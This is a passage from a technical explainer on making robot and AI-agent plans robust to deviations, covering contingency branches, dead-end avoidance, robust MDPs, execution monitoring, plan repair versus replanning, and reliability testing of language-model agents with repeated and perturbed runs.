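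The algorithm starts with the cheapest plan that works if every action is as quick as possible. In this example, that plan uses the shuttle. The algorithm then goes through the actions from last to first and works out how long each can take before the rest of the plan becomes unsafe. If an action might take longer than that, the algorithm uses an ordinary planning program to find another way to finish from that point. The resulting plan is to take the shuttle if the flight lands early enough and the taxi otherwise.

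Even a small branching plan needs checking. The paper's plan allows the shuttle at any time before 85, but a shuttle that leaves at 84 and takes 60 arrives at 144, too late to register. The latest safe shuttle departure is 80. The taxi is safe even after the slowest flight, which lands at 120. If all flight times in the range are equally likely, one flight in nine lands by 80. With the cutoff set at 80, the branch therefore saves 100 on one trip in nine and never risks missing registration.

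In Foss and Onder's tests, planning took 0.3 seconds without branches and 1.1 seconds with four. Covering every combination of surprises would take far more computation, since ten yes-or-no surprises have 1,024 combinations. Sometimes no branch can save the original plan, because the decision that makes it fail comes too early. In that case, the version of the algorithm in *A Hill-Climbing Approach for Planning with Temporal Uncertainty* (Foss and Onder, 2006) replaces the whole plan and starts checking again.

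Robots can store such alternatives in a behaviour tree, which specifies what to try next if a step fails. *Towards Agentic Robots* describes EmboTeam, a system that converts a planner's output into such a tree, including fallbacks. For language models, the method in *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* limits the number of branches by exploring alternatives only where the model is unsure.

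### Avoiding dead ends

A dead end is a state from which the executor cannot reach the goal, whatever it does. Neither a contingency branch nor replanning helps there, so the planner has to keep the executor out of dead ends or make sure it detects the danger before entering one.

The van can reach a dead end on the ring road without anything breaking. Suppose the lifting bridge is stuck open. If the driver turns back *t* minutes after passing the roundabout at 9:05, the van returns there at 9:05 plus 2*t*. The drive through town takes another 45 minutes, so the van arrives at 9:50 plus 2*t* and meets the 10:00 deadline only if *t* is at most 5. A driver who first sees the bridge at 9:15 is too late. If the plan includes a call to the bridge keeper by 9:10, the driver can still turn back in time, but the call doesn't help if the bridge sticks after 9:10.

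The lunar robots that Huang and colleagues studied follow a stricter version of this rule. To take a measurement, they may use only actions they can undo, so checking whether something is safe never causes permanent harm. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how many rounds of planning and acting a mission can take if its actions work and its measurements are conclusive. The proof assumes that a plan to reach the goal exists throughout the mission. The rule therefore guards against dead ends caused by the robot acting on a false assumption, but not against those caused by other events.

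Avoiding dead ends, states from which the plan cannot recover, usually makes a plan slower because it requires detours or extra measurements, and there may be no plan that avoids them. To confirm the benefit, the tester should count runs that end in a dead end separately from runs that only finish late. Programs that generate event-proof plans provide a stronger check because they rule out dead ends for every listed event.

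### Replacing the plan with a policy

If branches multiply, the planner can compute a policy instead, which gives an action for every state. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process. For each state *s* and action *a*, it specifies the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of each possible next state *s*′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the executor got there. The best achievable chance of success from *s* is then

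*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′),

where *V* is 1 in goal states and 0 in dead ends. A program can solve this by starting from rough values and recalculating them until they settle. The policy picks the action that achieves the maximum in each state.

A policy can handle any sequence of modelled deviations, but it inherits every error in the probabilities. A robust Markov decision process gives each probability a range instead of a single value, and the policy maximises the worst case:

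*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of min over *P* of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′).

Suppose the dispatcher estimates that, from the roundabout, the van succeeds 97 percent of the time on the ring road and 95 percent through town. Under an ordinary policy, the van takes the ring road. If the true figure could be anywhere from 90 to 99 percent for the ring road and from 93 to 97 percent for town, the van goes through town under the robust policy. If the original estimates were right, going through town lowers the chance of success by two percentage points.

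The usual way to solve a robust process assumes that the worst case can occur separately in every state. This keeps the calculation manageable but can make the policy too cautious. For example, the worst case might combine stormy-morning traffic on one stretch of road with holiday traffic on the next. Allowing only combinations that could occur together makes the problem NP-hard in general.

Planners for language models can also account for the spread of outcomes. *PlanU* (2025) describes one that keeps a distribution of possible values for each choice instead of a single number. In tests, its success rate fell as actions failed more often, but stayed above that of a version without distributions.

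### What robustness costs

Every remedy so far can use up time, money or chances of a better result, so the planner has to decide how much robustness to buy. A chance constraint makes that decision explicit. The planner looks for the cheapest plan π whose risk of failure is at most a chosen limit δ:

minimise cost(π) subject to Pr(π fails) ≤ δ.

*Robust Execution for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Blackmore, 2007) gives the example of an underwater vehicle that must reach a target without hitting two obstacles. If a 10 percent chance of failure is allowed, the best route goes through the gap between the obstacles, but with a limit of 1 percent, it goes around both and uses more fuel. A limit of zero is usually impossible to meet, because common models of noise, such as the normal distribution, allow errors of any size.

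Blackmore's method estimates a plan's probability of failure from a sample of possible disturbances, called particles. With 100 particles and a 10 percent limit on that probability, it looks for the best plan that fails for no more than ten of them. The estimate approaches the exact probability as the number of particles grows. With only a few, the plan may suit those particular disturbances and fail more often on others, so it needs testing on fresh samples.

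A planner can split a limit on the whole plan's risk of failure among its steps. If the steps' individual risks add up to 5 percent, the chance that at least one step fails is at most 5 percent, whether or not the failures are independent.

When probabilities are unavailable, planners can use robust optimisation to look for the best plan that survives every deviation in a set. Protecting against all the worst values at once can sacrifice a lot of performance. In 2004, Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim called this loss "the price of robustness" and proposed a way to reduce it. The planner chooses a number Γ and protects the plan against any Γ of the uncertain quantities taking their worst values while the rest are as expected. The ring-road plan has 20 minutes of slack, and its three delays can reach 5, 9 and 10 minutes. It passes with Γ = 2, because the two longest delays total 19 minutes,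 but fails with Γ = 3, because all three total 24.

Bertsimas and Sim also showed that if *n* quantities vary independently and symmetrically around their expected values, the chance of failure is at most exp(−Γ²/(2*n*)). Suppose 100 steps run back to back, and each may finish up to a minute early or late. Complete protection takes 100 minutes of slack. With Γ = 30, the plan needs only 30 minutes of slack, and the chance of a longer overall delay is at most 1.1 percent. The formula does not apply if the steps share a cause of delay.

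*Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments*, by Pimentel and Brem, measured what plans give up for robustness in an experiment with branching plans. A simulated robot stacks five blocks worth 1 to 5 points, and its score is the sum of each block's worth times its height. Each move has a 72 percent chance of success. The planner scales outcomes to a value *V* between 0 and 1, then maximises the average of *V*^(1 − *R*), where *R* is a "robustness factor". With *R* = 0.5, a guaranteed quarter of the maximum is as good as a 50 percent chance of the maximum and nothing otherwise. With *R* = 0.6, the same guaranteed result is as good as a 57 percent chance of the maximum, so the planner favours modest, safer results more strongly.

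The plan for *R* = 0.5 could reach 51 points, but only if all six moves succeeded, which had a 14 percent probability. The plan for *R* = 0.6 could reach at most 43, but two successful moves were enough to put the most valuable block in its final place and secure at least 23. Over 10,000 simulations of each plan, raising *R* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the average score by less than 2 percent, from 32.06 to 31.50, and reduced the standard deviation from 9.67 to 6.82. Scores below 23 also became rarer.

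One objection is that making a plan more robust makes it too conservative. Foss and Onder point out that a planetary rover that allows for the slowest case at every step may sit idle and do fewer experiments. The usual reply is that the planner can adjust the limit on risk, as Caserta and colleagues did for a simulated week of 50 operations. The table shows how the upper limit on the worst day's risk of an overrun changed with the schedule's combined minutes of idle time and overtime, with overtime weighted more heavily.

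| Priority given to reliability | Upper limit on the worst day's risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 58.9% | 1,777 |
| Moderate | 46.3% | 1,768 |
| Lowest equal limit found for all days | 36.2% | 2,373 |
| Very high | 26.3% | 5,185 |

The first improvement in robustness did not raise the plan's cost, while the last more than doubled it. The objection therefore holds for extreme settings but not for robustness in general.

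To choose a setting, the dispatcher needs to know what a failure costs. With the normally distributed travel times from earlier, the town route succeeds 99.4 percent of the time and the ring road 95.2 percent. If the town route costs £3 more per trip, it is worth taking when a late box costs more than about £70. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the town centre will close, the town route's advantage shrinks to about 0.6 percentage points, and a late box would have to cost nearly £500 to justify the extra £3.

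## Monitoring, repairing and replanning during execution

Execution can deviate from even a careful plan in ways that nobody allowed for. The executor then has to notice the deviation, decide whether it matters, and respond early enough to help.

### What to watch

Most deviations don't affect the rest of the plan, so an executor only needs to monitor the conditions that the remaining actions and the goal depend on. It can find them by regression, working backwards from the goal to the current step. For example, once the van has crossed the lifting bridge, the driver no longer needs to monitor the bridge but still has to monitor the fuel and the time.

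Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) arranged these conditions in a "triangle table", which has a row for each action and one for the goal. Its columns show where each necessary fact comes from. PLANEX, the program that carried out Shakey's plans, used the table to choose each action. In the paper's example, the robot fetches a box from the next room.

| | True at the start | Made true by step 1 | Made true by step 2 |
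|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: go through door 1 into room 2 | Robot in room 1; door 1 joins the rooms | | |
| Step 2: push box 1 through door 1 into room 1 | Box 1 in room 2; door 1 joins the rooms | Robot in room 2 | |
| Goal: a box in room 1 | Box 1 is a box | | Box 1 in room 1 |

The conditions that must hold before the robot can begin at step 2 are in the row for step 2 and every row below it, but only in the columns for the start and step 1. The remaining column lists what step 2 itself will achieve. The robot and box 1 must be in room 2, door 1 must join the rooms, and box 1 must be a box. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson call such a block of the table a kernel.

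After every action, PLANEX checks the kernels from last to first and acts on the first one that holds. If somebody has already carried the box into room 1, the goal's kernel holds and the robot stops. If a push fails and leaves the robot and the box in room 2, the robot pushes again. If no kernel holds, STRIPS makes a new plan. This plan depends on only a handful of the roughly 160 logical statements in Shakey's model of its seven rooms.

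The tables can also use variables in place of particular rooms and doors. If the robot is going from one room through a second into a third and finds the last door locked, PLANEX may be able to reuse the first part of the plan to reach the third room through a fourth.

A simpler executor would check only the next action's precondition, but it would often detect problems too late. At the roundabout, the van can still turn onto the ring road while the bridge is up, so this check finds no problem until 9:15. A kernel includes the conditions that later actions require, so the driver who hears the radio notice at 9:04 knows immediately that it affects the plan.

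### New objects and doubtful sightings

A triangle table can't show that a plan has become incomplete. Suppose a robot has to put all the groceries in a cupboard, and it opens a container and finds another one inside. Every remaining action still works, but the plan no longer reaches the goal.

*Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* describes a system called Robust-TAMP, which asks a language model for a correction only if the robot has seen an object that the goal covers but the remaining plan omits, or if an irrelevant object is blocking a spot where the robot has to put something. For example, the robot has to move a phone that lies where a mug should go, but can ignore the same phone elsewhere. In kitchen tasks, replanning for every newly visible object raised the number of planner calls from 4.2 to 5.5 per trial, while the success rate stayed at 95 percent.

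An apparent deviation from the plan may also be a perception error. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to assess whether each fact holds. In one example, a radio stands behind the robot's gripper and the model mistakenly identifies the robot as holding a book. These models' answers can change sharply from one image to the next, so a robot that replanned after every unexpected answer might spend most of its time replanning.

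The robot therefore keeps a probability for each fact and updates it by multiplying odds. Suppose it starts undecided about whether a cabinet is open, and two images each suggest an 80 percent chance. The odds become 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is 94 percent. If a third image suggests only 20 percent, the estimate falls back to 80 percent. The robot plans for a set of likely states whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, and it replans in three cases:

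- The probability that the plan covers the true state falls below the threshold.
- The next action no longer looks safe, for example because the model becomes less certain as the robot approaches an object.
- The plan ends and the goal still seems unmet.

Multiplying odds treats each image as independent evidence. If the model makes the same mistake about the radio every time, each new image increases the robot's confidence in that mistake.

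Azran and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks. The table compares it with a method that used the same vision-language model but treated the model's single best reading of the scene as correct.

| Tasks | First plan valid | Task completed | Planner calls per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 67% against 40% | 87% against 40% | 2.3 against 4.4 |
| Medium | 50% against 50% | 57% against 21% | 1.5 against 6.4 |
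| Hard | 22% against 22% | 67% against 0% | 1.9 against 10.3 |

On the medium and hard tasks, the two methods produced valid first plans equally often, so the difference in success must have arisen later. The comparison doesn't show how much the triggers contributed, because the methods also plan differently. The samples look small, since the percentages could come from as few as 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard trials.

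### Continue, repair, replan or stop

If the conditions for the rest of the plan still hold, the executor should continue. If they don't, it can repair the plan by changing the affected part, or replan from the current state. When no plan reaches the goal, or there is no time to find one, it should stop somewhere safe. For example, a driver who can't reach the clinic can take the vaccine back to the depot's fridge, whereas parking in the sun would spoil it. The plan should therefore include safe places to stop before execution begins.

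*EvoPlan* handles problems during execution at two levels. If a person comes too close, its software marks a wider area around them on the robot's map and resends the same destination. It calls the planner only for larger problems, such as a blocked route.

In practice, replanning and repair overlap. Fikes and colleagues note that when PLANEX called STRIPS to replan, a few actions were typically enough to bring the robot back to a point where the rest of the old plan worked. They rejected making a whole new plan after every step as too inefficient.

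### Is repair easier than replanning?

*Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) proves that repairing a plan is not guaranteed to be easier than making a new one in the worst case. Repair can be harder if the program also has to keep as much of the old plan as possible. For some kinds of task, finding a new plan takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a repair can keep a given number of the old steps is NP-complete. This is true even if the old and new tasks start in the same state and their goals differ in a single fact.

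The proof turns a logic puzzle into a plan-repair problem. The puzzle has *m* true-or-false variables. For each variable, the old plan contains one action that rules out "true" and one that rules out "false". To reach the new goal, the program has to delete at least one action from each pair. If it may delete only *m* actions, it has to choose one value for every variable, and the new plan works only if those values solve the puzzle. Without the limit, it could delete both actions from every pair, which would leave every value available and make the goal easy to reach, so the difficulty comes entirely from having to preserve the old plan.

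Nebel and Koehler also timed two programs that adapt old plans. When the old and new block-stacking tasks were least similar, one program sometimes took more than five times as long to modify a plan as to make a new one. Such programs spend part of their time working out which objects in the old plan correspond to those in the new task. A robot repairing the plan it is carrying out doesn't need to do this, because the objects are the same. Nebel and Koehler conclude that keeping as many steps as possible makes sense only when abandoning planned steps has a downside of its own.

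In 2006, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, in *Plan stability*, argued that such costs are common enough for similarity to the old plan to be a goal in its own right. They call this similarity stability. A simple way to measure it is to count the changes:

distance = (actions dropped from the old plan) + (actions added in the new one).

Suppose five vans share 20 deliveries, and one breaks down with three still to make. Giving those three to another van removes three actions and adds three, for a distance of 6 from the original plan. A new plan might finish ten minutes sooner but reassign 15 deliveries, for a distance of 30. If the boxes are already in the vans, moving them between vans could easily take longer than the ten minutes saved. A weakness of this count is that it treats a swapped driver and a cancelled operation as equally disruptive.

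According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), Fox and colleagues' experiments showed that repair could produce new plans faster than replanning from scratch, and with fewer revisions. This is consistent with Nebel and Koehler's proofs, which concern the worst case. But Fox and colleagues' program did not guarantee the smallest possible change. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* provides the first method that does, by rewriting the repair as an ordinary planning problem whose optimal solution is the plan closest to the old one.

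In Robust-TAMP, a recent method, a language model writes only the corrective actions, labels each group urgent or deferrable, and proposes where to insert it. Urgent corrections go first, and the rest of the plan keeps its order. The paper compares this method with several alternatives on seven task types, with ten runs per task type for each method.

| How the system changes the plan | Kitchen tasks completed | Grill tasks completed |
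|---|---|---|
| Inserts corrections by urgency | 95% | 87% |
| Always inserts them first | 90% | 30% |
| Always adds them at the end | 53% | 30% |
| Rewrites the whole remaining plan | 75% | 57% |

Inserting corrections by urgency succeeded in 64 of 70 trials, while rewriting the plan succeeded in 47, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A language model may omit or misorder steps each time it rewrites a plan, so keeping the correct part of the plan has an advantage that it wouldn't have with a planner that never makes such errors. The other rows show that a repair in the wrong place can be worse than a new plan, because the order of steps matters. For example, the robot has to clear an obstruction before it puts something there.

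Letting unaffected actions continue while the language model works saved only about ten seconds of waiting per correction, out of more than two minutes. Grill tasks succeeded 87 percent of the time with this feature and 67 percent without it, but each figure comes from only 30 trials, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Why recovery matters most in long tasks

Small error rates add up over a long plan. Suppose each of *n* steps goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the executor catches and fixes a share *c* of the errors. The plan succeeds with probability

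(1 − *p*(1 − *c*))*ⁿ*.

With steps that succeed 99 percent of the time, the results are:

| Errors caught and fixed | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| Half | 60.6% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99 in 100 | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Fixing nine in ten errors has the same effect as cutting every step's error rate to a tenth. A plan can then be about ten times as long with the same chance of success, but even longer plans will still usually fail.

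An executor has to both detect an error and repair it, so if it detects 95 percent of errors and repairs 95 percent of those, *c* is only about 90 percent. Errors in the planner's model also lower *c*, because retrying doesn't fix them.

Spare time can matter just as much, because the executor needs it to make repairs. In the 100-step plan, about 26 percent of runs have two or more errors. If the deadline leaves time for only one repair, the success rate of an executor that can fix nine in ten errors falls from 90.5 to 69.9 percent.

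In Robust-TAMP's main test, the system relied heavily on recovery. It succeeded in 129 of 140 trials (92.1 percent), but 85 of those successes came after at least one recorded failure, and only 44 trials (31 percent) finished without one. The system found 179 of the 257 failures while checking proposed plans, before the robot acted on them. The language model's first assessment of a correction's urgency was right only 58.8 percent of the time.

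The best competing method completed 45 percent of the same tasks using the same language model. For both methods, the prompts for the grill tasks included worked examples. Without the examples, Robust-TAMP completed 68.6 percent of the tasks and the competing method 43.6 percent, so nearly half of Robust-TAMP's lead depended on them.

### Does fast replanning make robust plans unnecessary?

Preparing for deviations may seem a waste of effort if a computer can produce a new plan in a second, and some good evidence supports this view. FF-Replan won the probabilistic track of the 2004 International Planning Competition, according to the blogger treszkai (2018), even though it ignores the fact that actions can have several outcomes. It makes an ordinary plan and, if something unexpected happens, makes another. In Lima and colleagues' robot tests, an executor that simply replanned succeeded at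 least as often as one that reordered actions during execution.

Siddiqui, Islam and Noor (2026), in *A Temporal Planning Approach for Intelligent Flood Response*, tested replanning on simulated rescue operations with teams, buses and trucks. They interrupted 49 plans near the middle, 24 with a blocked road and 25 with more people to evacuate. An ordinary planning program, starting from scratch, found a new plan every time. In 38 cases it took less time than the original planning, because part of the task was already done.

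Blocked roads lengthened the whole operation by a median of 0.9 percent. Extra evacuees lengthened it by 6.6 percent, though any plan would need more time to move more people. In several large cases the operation became shorter because the new plan was better than the rest of the old one, an improvement that a repair keeping the old steps would have missed.

These tests left out the situations in which replanning is most likely to fail. Before blocking a road, Siddiqui and colleagues checked that every flooded area would still be reachable from a safe one. If any would be cut off, they added evacuees instead. The planner also received the new state immediately and had no deadlines to meet.

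*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiebaux, 2007) analyses which problems replanning can and can't solve optimally. Avoidable dead ends are central to the difference. Suppose a ford saves the van ten minutes, but one morning in ten the van gets stuck there until noon. A planner that assumes the usual outcome chooses the ford every day, so the van misses its deadline one day in ten. A faster planner doesn't help, because the van is already stuck by the time there is a reason to replan. Domshlak's robot has the same problem if it takes the shortest route without collecting a spare tyre.

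Late detection can also turn a recoverable problem into a dead end. A driver who first sees the stuck bridge at 9:15 is already too late, even if replanning is instant.

Replanning can also be slow or impossible. Robust-TAMP's language model typically took about 90 seconds per call, which is tolerable for a robot arm at a table but not for a van approaching a junction. Azran and colleagues point out that a robot that depends on a distant computer for its plans may lose the connection. Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux's tutorial *Probabilistic Temporal Planning* lists processing power, dead ends, safety and lost opportunities among replanning's weak points. A rover that reaches a site after its time window has closed can make a new plan, but it can no longer take the measurement it missed.

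The same tutorial describes the alternatives as flawed too. It calls conservative plans wasteful and plans with branches very difficult to make. How much preparation is worthwhile depends on how often replanning fails. If a harmful deviation occurs in a share *d* of runs and replanning rescues a share *r* of those, the success rate is

1 − *d*(1 − *r*).

Suppose deviations disrupt 20 percent of runs, and a more robust plan would halve that share. If replanning rescues 95 percent of the disrupted runs, the more robust plan raises the success rate only from 99 to 99.5 percent. If replanning rescues half of them, it raises the rate from 90 to 95 percent. Preparation is therefore most useful for deviations that are irreversible, hard to notice in time or resource-intensive to fix. The executor can handle most of the others as they arise.

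### Measuring a plan together with its executor

The success rate of a plan and its executor together doesn't show which of them is responsible for the result. To separate their effects, a tester can run each of two plans with each of two executors under the same deviations. Suppose the test gives these results:

| | Executor never replans | Executor replans |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap plan | 80% | 96% |
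| Robust plan | 92% | 97% |

The robust plan raises the success rate by 12 percentage points with the first executor and by one point with the second. A tester who tried only the second executor might reasonably choose the plan that uses fewer resources, then see it fail much more often on a robot that loses its connection to the planner.

Another useful test replaces one part of the system with a near-perfect version. Robust-TAMP replaced the language model with an "oracle" planner, and the same executor then succeeded on all 14 task types. This suggests that the 11 failures came mainly from the language model's planning rather than from the robot arm or its control software.

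A system's recovery rate, the share of errors it recovers from, is a poor measure by itself. Suppose system A makes errors in 90 of 100 runs and recovers in 81 of them, while system B makes errors in 10 and recovers in five. A has a recovery rate of 90 percent and B only 50, but B succeeds in 95 runs and A in 91. Partial completion can also mislead. One method compared with Robust-TAMP met 72 percent of the goal's requirements on average but completed only 19 percent of the tasks.

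The tester should also judge success independently of the system's own estimate of the world. Otherwise, a system that stops at the end of its plan may report success because it did not detect an error. Robust-TAMP's tests used the simulator's full record, and counted meat on the serving plate only if the robot had cooked it first.

The timing of deviations needs to vary, because a surprise at 9:04 and the same surprise at 9:14 can have opposite results for the van. Siddiqui and colleagues measure the resulting delay as

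(time already spent + length of the new plan − length of the original plan) / length of the original plan.

If execution deviates from a 60-minute plan after 30 minutes and the new plan takes 36 minutes, the operation becomes 10 percent longer. This formula leaves out planning time. That hardly matters when planning takes seconds, as it did in the flood tests, but it matters for Robust-TAMP, which spent an average of 355 seconds planning in trials that averaged 449 seconds.

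## Testing language-model agents by changing their conditions

Simulations and proofs need a plan that exists before execution. Many language-model agents never write one. They choose each action after seeing the result of the last, so their plan is only implicit in their choices and changes between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times on each task and found that they tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The order varied even though the researchers set the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever they could. Rounding differences and the load on a company's servers can still change the output, so checking the actions from one run reveals little about the next.

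The alternative is a perturbation test. The tester runs the agent normally, runs it again after a deliberate, controlled change, and compares the results.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a dispatcher uses an agent that books deliveries through software tools, and one task is to book a van that gets a box to the clinic by 10:00. The test has five steps:

1. Choose tasks whose end state a program can check. Here, the delivery system must contain a booking with the right box, address and time.
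2. Run each task several times with nothing changed.
3. Change one thing that leaves the correct end state the same, and run each task as many times again.
4. Grade every run by its end state.
5. Compare the changed and unchanged runs of each task.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | The request has typos and abbreviations |
| Tool format | The delivery system returns "9:40 AM" where it used to return "09:40" |
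| Tool faults | The booking tool sometimes times out |
| Context | Notes from an earlier conversation give the clinic's old address |

Grading the end state is fairer than comparing the agent's actions with a reference solution. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* points out that tools often overlap in what they do, so different sequences of actions can be equally correct. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) also compares end states when a request is reworded. If two requests ask for the same meeting, the calendar should look the same after both, even if the agent took different actions.

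The end state doesn't show whether the agent broke a rule along the way. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes the right customer's booking without verifying who is calling. The tester has to check such rules separately, and also has to check the answer key. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

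Many testers don't repeat runs under unchanged conditions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that an agent's score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. A three-point drop after a change may therefore be due to chance. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues shows that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole test, and a one-point improvement about 36. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one system led another by 0.054 in a single run, but the lead later shrank to 0.0035, with a confidence interval that included zero.

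Results on a single task vary even more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports very different scores from three runs of the same model on the same office task, especially when the task involves several applications. If an agent completes a task half the time, running it once under the original conditions and once under changed ones will produce a success followed by a failure a quarter of the time, even if the change has no effect. Testers can replay simulated traffic, but they usually can't replay an agent's randomness, so they have to repeat the runs.

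### Success in every run

An average success rate doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same tasks every time. For that, testers use pass^k, the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed. (The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one does.) If task *t* succeeds with probability *p*ₜ and runs are independent,

pass^k = the average of *p*ₜ*ᵏ* over all tasks.

Agents with the same average can have very different values.

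| Success rates of the tasks | Average | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 80% | 80% | 33% |
| Half 100%, half 60% | 80% | 54% |
| Four in five 100%, the rest 0% | 80% | 80% |

The dispatcher would probably prefer the last agent, because a person can take over the tasks it always fails. With the first agent, any booking might fail.

Pass^k can be estimated as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If eight of ten runs of a task succeed, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22 percent. Raising the success rate to the fifth power instead gives 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, but this method gives too high a figure on average.

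Agents' success rates vary widely across real tasks. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed runs of 22 models on 108 tasks from Toolathlon, a test using everyday and professional software. Each model attempted each task three times. All three runs succeeded for 12.5 percent of the model-task pairs, all three failed for 65 percent, and the results were mixed for 22.5 percent. The average success rate was about 24 percent. If every pair had the same chance of success, only 1.3 percent would have succeeded all three times.

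Three runs also miss some of the inconsistency. An agent with a 20 percent chance of succeeding at a task fails all three runs about half the time, so some of the pairs that always failed would have given mixed results over more runs.

A steady overall score can hide this variation. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of a mid-range model on 32 test cases under identical conditions. The model's overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, yet it passed only 15 cases in all five runs, failed one in all five, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others.

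Because pass^k rises with the average success rate, Rabanser and colleagues use a separate score for consistency. If *p̂* is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the score is the average over all tasks of

(2*p̂* − 1)².

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate. With few runs, the score also makes inconsistent agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.2 on average with five runs, but its score would approach zero over many runs.

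Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in every model they tested. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps partly because there were more tasks that they failed on every attempt.

### How runs of the same task diverge

Lee also looked for differences between successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one being studied. Each run's overlap with this list is the number of tools in both the run and the list, divided by the number in either. If the list has five tools and a run uses four of them plus one other, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67.

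In the mixed pairs, the overlap averaged 0.06 higher in successful runs than in failed ones. The difference was not detectable in the first half of the run and became statistically significant only three-quarters of the way through. After an agent used a tool that was not on the list, the chance that its next tool was also not on the list rose by 22.7 percentage points.

Lee concludes that agents drift gradually away from the usual solution and that this drift causes failures. But an agent that is already in trouble may try several unusual tools in a row, so the drift could be a symptom. Lee acknowledges that the data also can't rule out a hidden cause of both the drift and the failure. Low overlap with the usual tools is a weak warning sign of failure, since in about 40 percent of the mixed pairs, successful runs were no closer to the usual tools than failed ones.

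One proposed use is to check each run at the three-quarter mark and restart the third of runs with the lowest overlap. Lee estimates that this would raise the success rate of those runs from 44.9 to 53.7 percent, but did not test it. Lee assumes that every restarted run stays as close to the usual tools as successful runs do. An ordinary new run would do less well. Across the mixed pairs, 49.4 percent of runs succeeded, which suggests a gain of about 4.5 points rather than 8.8. Restarting also discards most of a run's work, and it can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

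### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 airline tasks and 165 questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as browsing the web and reading files. Besides the five unchanged runs, they tried three kinds of change:

- five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user;
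- different data formats and tool interfaces, with changes such as renamed fields and new date styles;
- tool faults, with a 20 percent probability on each call.

The score for each kind of change is

*R* = min(success rate with the change / success rate without it, 1).

Most models scored close to 1 under tool faults and format changes. Under rewording, most of the leading models lost little on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, which limits the damage from a misreading, while misreading a GAIA question can lead the agent to run a different web search.

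Over the 24 months, success rates rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible ones on GAIA. This finding depends on how the study defines reliability. Its overall score averages consistency, robustness to the three changes, and how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The study deliberately leaves the number of tasks solved out of this score, and two of the three robustness scores were already too close to 1 to rise much. The score may therefore understate progress for a dispatcher who mainly wants more correct bookings.

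Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs a separate measure because two agents with the same success rate can differ in whether their failures are predictable. They accept the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable, but only when accuracy is nearly perfect.

Capping the ratio at 1 biases it downward. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of success on each of the 26 airline tasks, and a change has no effect. With one run of each task in each condition, the uncapped ratio will be above 1 about as often as below it. The cap reduces the high values to 1 and leaves the low ones unchanged, so the average score is about 0.95. With five runs of each task, it is about 0.98. A score of 0.95 may therefore reflect no loss, and the cap also hides any improvement. More runs reduce this error, but they don't make the 26 tasks more representative of what customers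 ask.

The near-perfect scores under faults are weaker evidence than the 20 percent figure suggests. According to the paper's pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with success chances of 30, 50 and 70 percent, before the agent sees a failure. The share of calls that fail from the agent's point of view is therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1 percent.

An agent that makes ten calls has a 19 percent chance of at least one failure. If every fault got through, the chance would be 89 percent.

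Some rewordings also change the task. GPT-4o wrote them, and the software removed only leftover formatting and very short versions. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording mentions France and Paris, which removes most of the reasoning the agent would have to do. Other rewordings could lose a detail. Every model received the same versions, so comparing the models is still informative, but the size of each model's loss depends partly on the quality of the rewording. On GAIA, the "format" changes also altered the questions, for example by changing capital letters and adding polite phrases, so they overlap with the wording test.

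A single score for reworded instructions also makes it hard to tell which kinds of rewording cause trouble. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes 29 kinds and tests them on agents built from small language models.

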